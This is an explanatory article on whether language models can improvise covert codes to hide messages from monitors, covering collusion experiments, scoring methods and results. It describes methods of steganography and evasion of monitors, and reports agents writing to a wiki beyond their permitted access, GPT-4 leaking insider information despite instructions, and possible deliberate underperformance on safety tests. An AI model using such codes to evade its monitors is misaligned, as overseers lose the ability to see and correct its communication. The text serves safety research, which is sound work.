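# Can language models improvise covert codes under monitoring? The measurements and what they mean for safety tests

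## What does it mean for a language model to improvise a covert code?

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, each fragment depending on what came before. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, or weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Companies increasingly run several models together, with one model's output becoming another's input, and many use a further model or program to monitor that output and stop anything harmful. A covert code is a convention for hiding information in ordinary-looking output so that an outsider, such as this monitor, won't notice it. Hiding messages this way is called steganography. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether a model can improvise a covert code when nobody has supplied one or trained the model to make one.

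### The prisoners' problem

The standard picture of covert communication is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and passes it on only if it looks innocent. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* explains that a cipher would not save them, because a warden who sees encrypted text will put both in solitary confinement. Encryption hides only the content of a secret message, so the prisoners need steganography, which hides the fact that the message exists.

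In experiments with language models, the prisoner who writes is the sender, the prisoner who reads is the receiver, and the warden is the monitor. A passive warden either lets a letter through or stops it, while an active warden also changes the wording to try to destroy any hidden message. Anderson recalls an American postal censor in the Second World War who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

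The United States and the Soviet Union wanted sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would transmit certain facts and no others. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) considered how such a sensor might secretly transmit more. In the smallest possible case, the host country has a key that decrypts each transmission, so it can confirm that the content is exactly the agreed message. But if two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same message, the transmitter can choose which one to send, and a partner who can tell them apart learns one extra bit, a yes or a no. The host finds nothing wrong because the decrypted message is the same either way. Ordinary language offers similar choices between equivalents in nearly every sentence.

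Encoded reasoning is closely related to hidden communication between models. Many models write out a chain of thought before answering, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) uses "encoded reasoning" for the case where a model hides steps of that reasoning inside its visible text. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026), hidden communication benefits another model that can decode it, while encoded reasoning benefits the model that wrote it. A model writing for itself doesn't have to match a partner's guesses, but it does have to get useful work done in the code, which a sender with a short secret to pass on does not.

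### Convention, execution and appearance

To use a covert code, two parties must share a convention, apply it correctly, and produce text that looks innocent. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) formalize the first requirement in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. The sender and receiver must agree, without communicating, on the possible hidden messages and on how to encode and decode them. The sender must then apply the rule while writing a competent text about something else, and the receiver must reverse it. Whether the text looks innocent depends on the monitor. Theorists compare its statistics with those of genuine text, whereas most experiments test only whether one particular monitor flags it.

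In tests by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was much better at some of these abilities than others. It converted text to a standard computer encoding and back correctly 92% of the time. Two copies choosing separately settled on the same scheme in about 56% of trials when the scheme was simple and 16% when it was complex. Pairs that tried to coordinate while evading an overseer, by modifying an ordinary text, succeeded about 26% of the time. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but agreeing on a complex scheme was clearly harder for GPT-4 than applying a rule it already knew.

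In a more recent game, from *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026), models failed in each of the three ways. A sender model was given two words, one of them the secret target, and had to describe both. A separate copy of the same model, the receiver, then had to name the target. A pair counted as a success only if the receiver was right twice, once with each word as the target, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In the harder version, the sender had to hide its signal from a third model.

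- **Convention.** On 30 word pairs that three models had all solved with copies of themselves, Shirnin and Kudelya mixed the partners. When Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read, success dropped to 40%. Both models could play the game; they had different ideas of what the signal should be.
- **Execution.** DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded on 98% of pairs when it could signal openly and on 24% when it had to conceal. The inspecting model flagged hardly anything. The sender had often gone round in circles over how to hide its signal until it ran out of its allotted length, and so delivered no finished text.
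- **Appearance.** With gpt-oss-120b on both sides, the receiver succeeded on 54% of pairs under concealment, but the figure falls to 39% once flagged messages count as failures. Part of its apparent skill consisted of markers that a casual reader could spot.

A single accuracy figure can hide which of these failures occurred. In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), several models wrote incident reports under a monitor while a receiver tried to work out a confidential finding. The receiver was right 22% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as sender and 4% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, both below the 25% expected from guessing. But the monitor passed 94% of Luna's final messages and only 10% of Sonnet's. Luna's messages mostly reached the receiver but gave it no usable information, whereas most of Sonnet's never arrived, so Sonnet's score is poor evidence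 about whether a receiver could have read them.

### Four values and four sentences

A small case, which Dineen and colleagues also made into an experiment, shows the difficulty of agreeing on a convention. A sender sees one of four secret values and may send any one of four sentences, all faithful summaries of the same public report. A code pairs each value with its own sentence. The first value can take any of the four sentences, the second any of the remaining three, and so on, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible codes. All 24 work perfectly, but the sender and receiver must agree on which one to use. A monitor that reads one sentence at a time will find each sentence true and harmless.

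Suppose the sender and receiver share nothing and each picks one of the 24 codes at random. Their codes then agree on all four values in 1 case out of 24, on two values in 6 cases, on one in 8, and on none in 9. Averaged over the 24 cases, the receiver is right exactly 25% of the time, the same as if it had ignored the sentence and guessed. This is the chance level for recovery accuracy, the share of trials in which the receiver names the hidden information correctly. Any one pair may score 0% or 50% by luck, so results from only a few pairs are weak evidence.

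If the sender keeps to one code, the receiver can learn it without an explanation, even if it is told after each round only whether it was right. For a given sentence, it can try the values one by one and rule out each one that fails. It will make 1.5 wrong guesses on average, and never more than three, before it knows what the sentence stands for. It will make about six errors across four sentences, and fewer if it also reasons that no two sentences can share a value.

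Each such sentence carries two bits. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that the amount of information leaked is a poor guide to the damage. If both parties can tell which fact in a confidential record would do the most harm, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis, a strategic sender can use the whole of a tiny channel to send that fact.

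### What the parties may share

Real parties usually have something in common, and whatever they share narrows down the 24 possible codes. If they can agree on a code beforehand through a private channel, or if a third party gives them a codebook, only one code remains. The models then just have to use that code correctly and make their messages look innocuous.

Repetition may reveal a fixed pairing of values and sentences, but two parties who share a secret key can change the pairing from message to message in an order that looks random to everyone else, even to a monitor that knows the general method. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) lists the main secure schemes built on language models and observes that every one of them needs something only the two parties hold. Anderson showed that, in theory, a shared secret isn't always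 necessary. A sender can encrypt a message under the receiver's public key and hide the result. Each possible recipient then tries to decrypt every message they see, and only the intended one succeeds.

Copies of one model share their weights, so the same choices stand out to them. Game theorists use the term "focal point" for a choice that separate parties tend to make without communicating because it stands out to each of them. If the four values have a natural order and so do the four sentences, both parties may line up the two orders and never consider the other 23 codes. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on choices of this kind. The models often did as well as people or better, and models of the same family agreed more often because their answers varied less. Schroeder de Witt describes such common ground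 as a codebook that exists before the parties meet. It is less private than a key because a monitor that runs the same model has the same weights, so the same choice may stand out to it too.

A history of past exchanges is harder for an outsider to copy. In the incident-report game of Dineen and colleagues, the sender and receiver were both copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. A receiver that remembered its earlier rounds with the sender recovered the finding from the final messages 98.8% of the time, while a receiver without that memory recovered it from the same messages 26% of the time. Feedback turns a history into a code because each party learns which readings worked. Dineen and colleagues also continued the four-sentence game from identical histories after eight rounds. Pairs that were still told whether they were right finished about 29 percentage points above pairs that no longer were.

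### Trained, prompted and improvised codes

A trained code is stored in the model's weights. Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 2,000 worked examples to encode an election year in its choice of opening sentence. There were 18 possible sentences, one for each year, and the model needed the year as an intermediate step toward its answer. Two of the six training runs still failed to produce a model that used the code accurately. A prompted code takes less work for the developer, because the instructions describe the scheme and the model only has to follow it.

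A language model improvises a code when it devises one during use, with its parameters fixed and without being given a code or trained to make one. The instructions may still call for concealment, as in Shirnin and Kudelya's game, as long as they don't specify the method. Dineen and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the parties also had no side channel for negotiating. Improvising models may still share weights, a history and feedback, so the models in two studies of "improvisation" can have very different amounts of help.

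Earlier research mostly worked nearer the top of this scale. Motwani and colleagues found that GPT-4 refused to pass insider information to a user until the two shared knowledge they could use to build a codebook, and then did so despite its instructions. Mathew and colleagues (2024), in *Steganography in Large Language Models*, showed that hidden codes can arise indirectly from optimisation, whether the learning changes a model's weights or works through the text in its context, and that some of these codes survive rewording. Karpov and colleagues (2025), in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, also used training by reward and found rudimentary abilities that improved markedly once the models received explicit guidance on the algorithm. These experiments established that models can use a covert code and that enough pressure can produce one, but they left open whether two models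 with fixed weights and instructions can arrive at a working code through their own choices.

### What a model can do and what it does unasked

Most of these results concern capability, which is what a model can do when asked. Propensity, which is what it does when nobody asks, needs separate evidence. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, give a clear example from a related game. Copies of one model took the same quiz, each with only some of the answers, and could leave notes for one another on a shared wiki if they happened to choose the same page title. When a rule prohibited sharing answers, 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the rule. Without it, they chose the same title and used one another's answers in 55% of the chances they had. A test that included the rule would therefore have recorded no coordination, even though the model was quite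 able to coordinate. The notes were open text, so the game measures agreement on a page title but not concealment.

Shirnin and Kudelya's results concern capability, since both parties knew the rules and were trying to succeed. Shirnin and Kudelya saw no successful coordination in a few informal attempts with a receiver that did not know about the game. Dineen and colleagues' experiments come closer to measuring propensity, because they instructed the sender to keep the finding confidential. But the team scored only when the receiver acted on that finding, so the experimenters had built in a reason to leak it.

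Motwani and colleagues describe when a model has a reason to collude secretly. They split the model's objective into a main goal and a set of conditions on how to reach it. If colluding serves the goal better than playing fair, and only visible collusion is penalized, then secret collusion scores higher than both fair play and open collusion. This can happen without any wish to deceive, as long as the objective rewards the outcome and the monitor doesn't detect how the model achieved it.

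In the clearest case of models communicating unasked outside the laboratory, the messages were not hidden. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Tan and colleagues note that the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. The agents wrote in plain language, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, some signed their pages with names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Any visitor could read the messages, and the wiki's volunteer moderators began deleting the pages in June. Outside researchers discovered the agents' involvement only in late August, when they went looking for unauthorised behaviour by AI systems.

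## How do researchers score a hidden message?

Recovery accuracy means little without the detection rate, which is the share of covert messages that the monitor flags. A sender that simply states the secret will have a recovery accuracy of 100%, but any monitor will flag all its messages. A sender can also avoid detection entirely by ignoring the secret and doing its public task, which leaves the receiver to guess. Researchers also need to know which messages each figure covers.

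### Recovered and unflagged

To measure how often secrets get through undetected, researchers have to score each message separately and count a success only when the receiver names the secret and the monitor lets the message pass. The overall recovery and detection rates are not enough to work this out. Suppose the receiver reads 60 out of 100 messages correctly and the monitor flags 40. If the receiver misread all 40 flagged messages, 60 secrets got through, but if it read all 40 correctly, only 20 did. In general, for a recovery accuracy r and a detection rate d, the share of messages that are both recovered and unflagged can be anywhere from r − d (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of r and 1 − d.

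Shirnin and Kudelya report scores for their word game with and without counting flags. Under concealment, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 11 percentage points ahead of gpt-oss-120b when flags were ignored and 25 points ahead when a flagged message counted as a failure. Their inspecting model acted as a casual reader and looked only for obvious markers, so the stricter score shows how many signals survive a casual reading. A monitor searching for codes might flag many more, but it might also flag more innocent messages, so researchers need to report a false alarm rate with the detection rate.

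Counting blocked messages as failures also lowers the score expected from guessing. If a monitor blocks 90% of messages and the receiver guesses among four secrets on the rest, the expected score is 2.5% instead of 25%. This helps explain Claude Sonnet 5's 4% score in the incident-report game of Dineen and colleagues. Only 16 of its 160 final messages got through, and the receiver was right on six of them, compared with the four it would have got right on average by guessing.

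Two codes can be equally easy for the receiver to read but differ greatly in how suspicious they look. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to hide short phrases in answers to everyday requests. Sender and receiver both knew the encoding rule, so the codes were prompted rather than improvised, but the scoring problems are the same. The texts fell into groups that used different kinds of textual pattern. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote nearly all the texts in two of these groups, and it recovered 157 of 158 phrases from one and 158 of 162 from the other.

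A monitor then rated texts from both groups, along with innocent answers to the same requests, for suspicion on a scale of 0 to 10. Tailor and colleagues compared each covert text with each innocent one, counting ties as half. The covert text had the higher rating 98% of the time in the first group and 72% in the second, where 50% would mean the monitor couldn't tell them apart. Recovery accuracy did not reveal this difference between the groups. The groups covered different requests, so the pattern may not account for the whole difference.

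Another way to combine the two measures is to replace the monitor's flag with an adversary who tries to guess the secret. In *SNEAK* (2026), a benchmark based on a party game, a model receives a secret word from a list and writes one message about it. Partners who know the word should be able to tell that the writer knows it too, while an adversary who has only the list should be unable to pick it out. A single graded score rewards recognition by partners and penalises correct guesses by the adversary. This tests secrecy differently from a flag, because how odd a message looks doesn't determine whether it gives away the word.

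### Each word takes a turn as the target

A receiver that chooses between two words will be right half the time by luck. If the target comes first in most trials, a receiver that always picks the first word will do better than that without reading the message. To remove this advantage, Shirnin and Kudelya test each pair of words twice, with word A listed first both times. Word A is the target on the first pass and word B on the second, and the receiver must be right on both. They call the resulting score the double-pass success rate.

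The chance level is 25% (½ × ½) because a random guesser has a ½ probability of being right on each pass. A receiver that always picks the first option is right on the first pass and wrong on the second, so it scores 0%. A receiver that always picks the same one of the two words, regardless of the message, also scores 0%.

A receiver can expect to score at most 25% if the descriptions reveal nothing about the target. Suppose it picks A with probability p, whichever word is the target. It will be right on the first pass with probability p and on the second with probability 1 − p, so it will succeed on both with probability p(1 − p). This is highest, at 25%, when p is ½, and it falls as the receiver favors one word more strongly, reaching 9% at p = 0.9.

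A score well above 25% over many pairs can't come from a fixed preference. A score below 25% is harder to interpret. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 9% under concealment before any flags were counted. A 90% preference for one option would produce that figure, but so would many unfinished descriptions, which also count as failures.

The double-pass rate is stricter than ordinary accuracy, and neither can be calculated exactly from the other. A receiver that is right on 80% of passes will have a double-pass rate of 64% if its mistakes are independent. The rate can range from 60%, if no pair has more than one mistake, to 80%, if the mistakes fall in the same pairs. A double-pass rate isn't directly comparable to accuracy in a game with four secrets, even though guessing gives 25% in both.

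Shirnin and Kudelya used only two words because, with three or more, a sender could write one description in a conspicuously different style and rely on the receiver to pick the odd one out. With two descriptions, each differs equally from the other, so the models need a shared idea of which style marks the target.

### Partly correct messages

When the secret is a phrase instead of a choice from a list, experimenters must decide how much of it the receiver has to get right. Tailor and colleagues ignore capitals, spaces and punctuation but otherwise require the exact phrase. A receiver fails if it answers "grow vegetables in pots" when the phrase was "grow veggies in pots".

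An all-or-nothing score makes sense for the final answer, but it doesn't show how close the sender came to writing the message correctly. A match ratio gives partial credit by dividing the number of places where the text carries the right symbol by the number where the rule requires one. If a message needs eight symbols and the sender gets six right, the match ratio is 6/8 = 0.75, while the all-or-nothing score is 0. Missing symbols count as wrong, so a sender can't improve its ratio by stopping early.

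Tailor and colleagues measured this fraction for rules that fix where each letter of the phrase must appear. Under the simpler rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini placed every letter correctly in 210 of 400 texts (53%), and its average match ratio was 0.78. If the model had placed each letter correctly with an independent probability of 0.78, it would have got a ten-letter phrase entirely right less than 10% of the time. Its mistakes were therefore probably concentrated in a minority of texts.

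Under a second rule, which needed almost twice as many sentences, GPT-5.4-mini placed every letter correctly in only 17 of 400 texts, and its match ratio fell to 0.23. Most of the failures occurred because the text was too short to hold the phrase, as 337 were. The model misplaced letters in 46 of the 63 texts that were long enough.

The match ratio expected by chance depends on the number of possible symbols. If a code has two symbols and uses them equally often, random text will match about half the time, so a ratio of 0.6 is weak evidence that the sender encoded anything. The same ratio would be strong evidence for a code with 26 letters.

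A perfect encoding is neither necessary nor sufficient for the receiver to recover the phrase. Across 2,400 texts under the two rules, the receiver recovered the phrase in 294 cases where the sender had not placed every letter correctly, and failed to recover it in 59 cases where the sender had.

### What the pair achieves and what the messages contain

To separate the sender's failures from the receiver's, Dineen and colleagues define two quantities. Suppose there are K equally likely secrets. Let P(m | s) be the probability that the sender, given its history so far, writes message m when the secret is s. Let Q(s | m) be the probability that the receiver, given its own history, names s when it reads m. The first quantity is the accuracy that this pair achieves:

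J = (1/K) · Σₛ Σₘ P(m | s) · Q(s | m)

J is the recovery accuracy to expect on a fresh secret, assuming that every message is delivered. To calculate it, researchers take each message the sender might write for a given secret and multiply its probability by the probability that the receiver will then name the right secret. They add up these products for each secret, then average the totals over all the secrets.

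The second quantity is the best accuracy open to an ideal receiver that knows the sender's habits exactly:

V = (1/K) · Σₘ maxₛ P(m | s)

When this ideal receiver reads a message, it guesses the secret for which the sender is most likely to write that message. To calculate V, researchers add up those highest probabilities, one for each message, and divide by the number of secrets, K. V ranges from 1/K, the chance level, when the sender writes the same way whatever the secret, to 1, when it never uses the same message for two secrets. J can't be larger than V, because a real receiver can do no better than always guess the most likely secret for each message.

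Say there are four secrets, A to D, and the sender writes sentence 1 for A, sentence 2 for B, and sentence 3 for both C and D. The ideal receiver always identifies A and B but only one of C and D, so V = 3/4. Now suppose the real receiver has learned only what sentence 1 means and guesses at random among all four secrets when it sees the other sentences. Its accuracy is J = (1 + ¼ + ¼ + ¼)/4, or about 0.44, which is 56 percentage points short of a perfect score. The sender lost 25 of those points by using one sentence for two secrets, and the receiver lost the other 31.

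A high V with a low J means that the messages differ depending on the secret, but this receiver can't decode them. A safety test that reported only J would find no leak, even though a receiver with more experience could extract the secrets from the same messages.

Dineen and colleagues found signs of this in their four-sentence game. After each game, they used its final messages and the true secrets to work out what each sentence had come to stand for, then applied that mapping to the messages from round four. The mapping decoded them 9.7 percentage points more accurately than the receiver had at the time (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 17.7 points). No mapping can beat the ideal receiver, so this difference is an estimate of the minimum amount by which V exceeded J. Most of the difference came from nine games in which the receiver finished with perfect accuracy. The result shows what the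 early messages contained, but because the mapping relied on later messages and the true secrets, it is unclear whether the receiver could have worked it out from its own history.

In free text a sender may never write the same message twice, so researchers can't estimate V just by counting. Tailor and colleagues gave a program the hidden phrase and had it check whether any of a fixed set of decoding procedures could extract that phrase from the text. In 168 of their 7,200 texts, the program found a phrase that the receiver had missed.

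The score can depend heavily on which model receives the message. Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same 158 texts, all with phrases that the program could extract. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered the phrases from 157 texts, GPT-5.4-mini from 19 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 from one. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the only receiver, the senders would have looked incapable.

Tailor and colleagues then looked at where the weaker receivers went wrong, using 72 texts from Gemini. GPT-5.4-mini had to follow instructions to extract the hidden symbols, then convert them into a phrase. It got the phrase right in 29 cases using the symbols it had extracted, and in all 72 when the experimenters supplied the correct symbols. Its errors therefore came from extracting the symbols.

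A checking program can also miss messages, because it finds only the patterns on its list. The receivers recovered 4,821 phrases, and for 946 of them the program found neither a known pattern nor the phrase written openly. Tailor and colleagues inspected the texts and added six patterns. The share of Gemini's texts with a verified phrase then rose from 43% to 71%, moving Gemini from last to first among the three models, though the texts were unchanged. Searching for more patterns also makes a chance match more likely, so they tested the six new ones on 1,500 texts paired with the wrong phrase and found no matches.

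### Did the secret come from the message?

A receiver may also be right for reasons unrelated to the message. The public report might contain a clue, or the secrets might come in a predictable order. Researchers studying agents that invent their own signals had already seen the opposite problem, in which the receiver ignores messages that carry information. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) distinguishes positive signalling, where messages carry information about the sender's situation, from positive listening, where messages affect what the receiver does. Only positive listening shows that the two are communicating. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends changing the message and observing whether the receiver's next action changes too.

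The most direct such test is to give the receiver a message that the sender wrote for a different secret. If the receiver is reading the message, it should name that secret instead. When Dineen and colleagues did this with pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol in the incident-report game, the receiver's answer switched to the other secret in all 160 trials. This is very strong evidence, because reading the swapped message should produce that particular wrong answer, not just a fall in accuracy.

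Swaps gave less clear results in the four-sentence game. With Sonnet 5 as sender and Sol as receiver, some swaps changed nothing because the sender had used the same sentence for both secrets. In the 581 trials where the sentence did change, the receiver named the secret that went with the replacement sentence 74% of the time and the true secret 8% of the time.

A second control replaces every message with the same standard reply, whatever the secret. The public report and the receiver's memory are unchanged, so any remaining accuracy above chance must come from them. With the standard reply, the Sol receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Dineen and colleagues count a game as evidence of a leak only if its final accuracy is significantly above both chance and this control. Each game ended with 16 test messages, and after correcting for testing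 ten games at once, a receiver needs at least ten right answers to beat chance.

The third control gives the original message to a receiver whose history has been removed. The Sol receiver then scored near chance. In one game with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as sender, however, the receiver still identified 13 of 16 findings, because the sender had used a recognisable letter pattern. Those messages did carry the secret, but a monitor running the receiver's model might have been able to read it too.

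The controls distinguish three explanations for the same high accuracy:

| Source of the receiver's answer | Message written for another secret | Standard reply | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code learned in earlier rounds | Names the other secret | Falls to chance | Falls to chance |
| A code that any copy of the model would recognise | Names the other secret | Falls to chance | Stays high |
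| A clue in the public report | Names the true secret | Stays high | Stays high |

Swaps work best when the replacement is as plausible as the original. Tailor and colleagues edited texts so that they encoded a different phrase, and Gemini 3.5 Flash returned the new phrase in 48 of 49 cases. When they changed only one letter of the hidden phrase, it returned the new version in 4 of 58 cases and the old one in 44. For example, it returned the original phrase when an edit turned "media" into a non-word, but the new phrase when an edit turned "care" into "case". The model seems to have been correcting apparent spelling mistakes. If so, it was relying partly on which phrases are likely, and an ordinary recovery score would have attributed its answers entirely to the message.

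### What an outsider gains from the same message

The receiver without a history is an example of a reader who doesn't know the code. Anwar and colleagues use such a reader to define a more general measure, the steganographic gap. The gap is how much more a message helps a reader who knows the code than an equally capable reader who doesn't.

The first step is to choose a task on which the hidden information would be useful, with known right answers and a way of scoring them, such as accuracy. Both readers then attempt the task with and without the message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each is right 50% of the time without it. With the message, the informed reader is right 90% of the time and the uninformed reader 60%. The calculation is then:

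- The informed reader's gain is 90 − 50 = 40 percentage points.
- The uninformed reader's gain is 60 − 50 = 10 points.
- The steganographic gap is 40 − 10 = 30 points.
- The normalised gap is 30/40 = 0.75.

Both readers can use the part of the message worth 10 points, so that part is not hidden. The normalised gap is the share of the message's value to the informed reader that the other reader can't get, which here is three-quarters.

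Anwar and colleagues compare gains because the two readers may start from different levels. If the uninformed reader went from 70% to 80%, its gain would still be 10 points and the gap would still be 30. But comparing gains does not fully correct for different starting levels. A reader that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, so even a completely open message that gave the other reader 40 points would show a gap of at least 35. A weak reader that rises from 30% to 80% gains 50 points, which makes the gap −10 and the normalised gap −0.25. Anwar and colleagues saw negative gaps when they used a smaller model as the uninformed reader. This is why the two readers must be equally capable.

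The normalised gap also becomes unstable when the message hardly helps the informed reader. If the informed reader gains two points and the other reader gains one, the normalised gap is 0.5, but the one-point difference may be noise.

The formal definition uses the best performance each reader could achieve, while an experiment measures only the performance its prompts elicit. A poor prompt for the uninformed reader makes the gap look too large. The gap looks too small if the informed reader performs poorly or deliberately holds back. Even a correctly measured gap isn't proof of intent, since the uninformed reader may just be worse at understanding that kind of text. Anwar and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several uninformed readers of different ability. A gap that persists even with very capable readers is better evidence of a code.

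The choice of task matters just as much. If a message conveys the time of an escape and the experimenters test whether it helps with arithmetic, they will find no gap. Anwar and colleagues propose a set of tasks based on specific threats. The experimenters must also be able to show the same message to both readers and test their responses safely. The effect must appear during the test, so they would miss a receiver that stored the information for later use.

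Treating the standard reply as the no-message case gives a rough estimate of the gap in the incident-report results. The Sol receiver with its history gained about 71 points, from 27.5% to 98.8%. The receiver without a history reached 26.2%, about one point above guessing. The gap is therefore roughly 70 points, and the normalised gap is about 0.98.

The gap doesn't measure how a message looks. A page of obvious cipher that only the informed reader could use would have a normalised gap of 1, even though any monitor would stop it. Shirnin and Kudelya's inspecting model had to flag obvious markers but not identify the target, so their filtered score doesn't show whether an outsider could have worked it out. To show that a message is both inconspicuous and private, an experiment needs a monitor to judge it and an uninformed reader to try to use it.

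## Can two models share a code without ever having communicated?

Two copies of a model running in separate sessions have no shared history and no secret key, so any code between them has to come from focal points, the choices that their shared weights lead both to favour. The code works better the more strongly the copies favour the same choices, but it is less secret if others would think of those choices too.

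### How identical weights can replace an agreement

Aharon and colleagues illustrate focal points with two players who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random choices would match once in 100 attempts on average, but people do much better because many of them pick 1, 50 or 100.

The same reasoning applies to a language model that has favourites. If it chooses option i with probability pᵢ, two copies choosing independently will match with probability

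p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

A model with no preference among 100 options matches its copy 1% of the time. If the model picks one option 80% of the time, the copies match at least 64% of the time. A strong preference is enough to make the copies match often, even if neither reasons about the other.

Much of the agreement between models seems to come from habits like this. Aharon and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions took three forms: pick any answer, guess what another participant would pick, or try to give the same answer as a partner. The coordination index measures how often two randomly chosen participants agree. If n participants answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

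CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

For example, if seven of ten participants choose one answer and three choose another, the index is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or about 0.53.

The models agreed more than people did when the instruction was simply to pick. Their lead shrank when the task was to guess or coordinate, and people clearly beat them on the Nottingham questions. People tend to have different favourites and set them aside when they need to match a partner. The models already agreed without being asked to match, and their agreement rose less when they were asked.

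More reasoning didn't help either. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned for longer, it often produced an elaborate argument and then chose an option by its position, such as the first in a list that the experimenters had shuffled. That rule fails when two parties see the list in different orders. Asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect, but asking for the most culturally relevant option markedly improved agreement.

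A covert code is harder to agree on than a quiz answer, because the sender has a secret and an instruction to hide it, while the receiver has a finished text and an instruction to find something in it. Because these inputs differ, even two copies of the same model may choose different codes. A code also involves several choices, such as where to put the signal and what each symbol means. If two copies match on each of three independent choices 80% of the time, they match on all three only 51% of the time. Tan and colleagues cite experiments by Rippin and colleagues (2026) in which agreement was weaker when models had to settle on one exact steganographic scheme.

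A weak focal point becomes more useful when there are many copies. In Tan and colleagues' page-title game, averaged over five models, copies found and used a missing answer in 17% of their chances when there were two copies and in 56% when there were 128. Suppose half of the copies choose the same title and the rest choose titles that nobody else uses. One reader and one writer will choose the same title 25% of the time. With eight writers, the reader will find a page almost 50% of the time, because at least one writer will nearly always have used the popular title. A hidden message left in a public place could also have many readers, though each would still have to notice it.

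### Seven models and 300 pairs of words

Shirnin and Kudelya designed *For Your Eyes Only* to find out whether a model could leave a signal for a later copy of itself, perhaps one that starts running after the first has been shut down. The sender described two words, one of them the target, and an isolated receiver had to name the target. The researchers told the sender that its reader would be a future copy with no memory of the conversation, and told the receiver that it had written the descriptions itself and deliberately put something in them. Both therefore knew there was a signal but had no guidance on what form it should take.

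The 300 word pairs came from collections that psychologists built from people's ratings. A hundred were near-synonyms such as "area" and "region", a hundred were abstract, and a hundred were concrete, such as "vessel" and "hotel". In the free condition, the sender could write anything. In the constrained condition, it had to avoid openly marking the target and was told that another model would reject obvious markers. The filtered score uses the same constrained texts but also counts a trial as a failure if the inspector, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, flagged the text.

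| Model | Free | Constrained | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96.3% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 65.0% | 64.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.3% | 53.7% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.3% | 24.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.0% | 8.7% | 4.7% |

These are double-pass scores, so guessing gives at most 25%. The free scores aren't evidence of a covert code, because senders often just announced the target word. More surprisingly, two models scored below 80% even though nothing prevented them from writing down the answer.

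Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost very little when it had to conceal its signal, and still succeeded on 275 of the 300 pairs (91.7%) after filtering. The other six models fell to between 4.7% and 64%. Some of those lower scores still represent real communication. A filtered score of 36.7% means 110 successes, whereas guessing would produce 75 on average and hardly ever more than 100.

The kind of word made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's filtered scores were 92% on near-synonyms, 93% on abstract words and 90% on concrete ones, which suggests its signals depended little on what the words meant. Shirnin and Kudelya had expected near-synonyms to be harder, because descriptions of similar things leave less room for a distinctive signal. The main exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose filtered score was 50% on concrete words but 31% on abstract words and 35% on near-synonyms, even though its constrained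 scores were similar. Shirnin and Kudelya could not explain the difference.

In the texts, they found signals in the spelling or layout of a description and in its vocabulary, where the sender had worked a word connected with the game into an otherwise natural sentence. Sometimes the models succeeded even though their reasoning made no sense. The sender had misapplied a rule, and the receiver had ignored the rule and named the correct word for an unrelated reason.

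Shirnin and Kudelya suggest that a sender that has trouble with a rule writes the target's description in a slightly denser or stiffer style, and that a copy of the same model responds to the style without identifying it. If so, a monitor reading the receiver's written reasoning would get a false account of how the code worked. However, they chose their examples by hand, and a receiver guessing at random would still get half of its individual guesses right. A better test would be to rewrite both descriptions in the same style and see whether the receiver's accuracy falls.

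The inspector in the test behind Gemini's 91.7% score was a casual reader, designed to let spelling patterns through, so a determined monitor might still catch the messages. The receiver also knew there was something to find, which a real receiver might not. In the informal trials, no receiver succeeded without being told this.

Other features of the experiment could have made the scores too low. The sender had only one attempt, and its reasoning and descriptions together could not exceed 2,500 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). A model that recognised the game as a safety test might also have performed badly on purpose. Shirnin and Kudelya used one English prompt for each role and settings that removed most of the randomness from the output, so it isn't known how much the results depend on the prompts' wording.

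### Pointing to the wrong word

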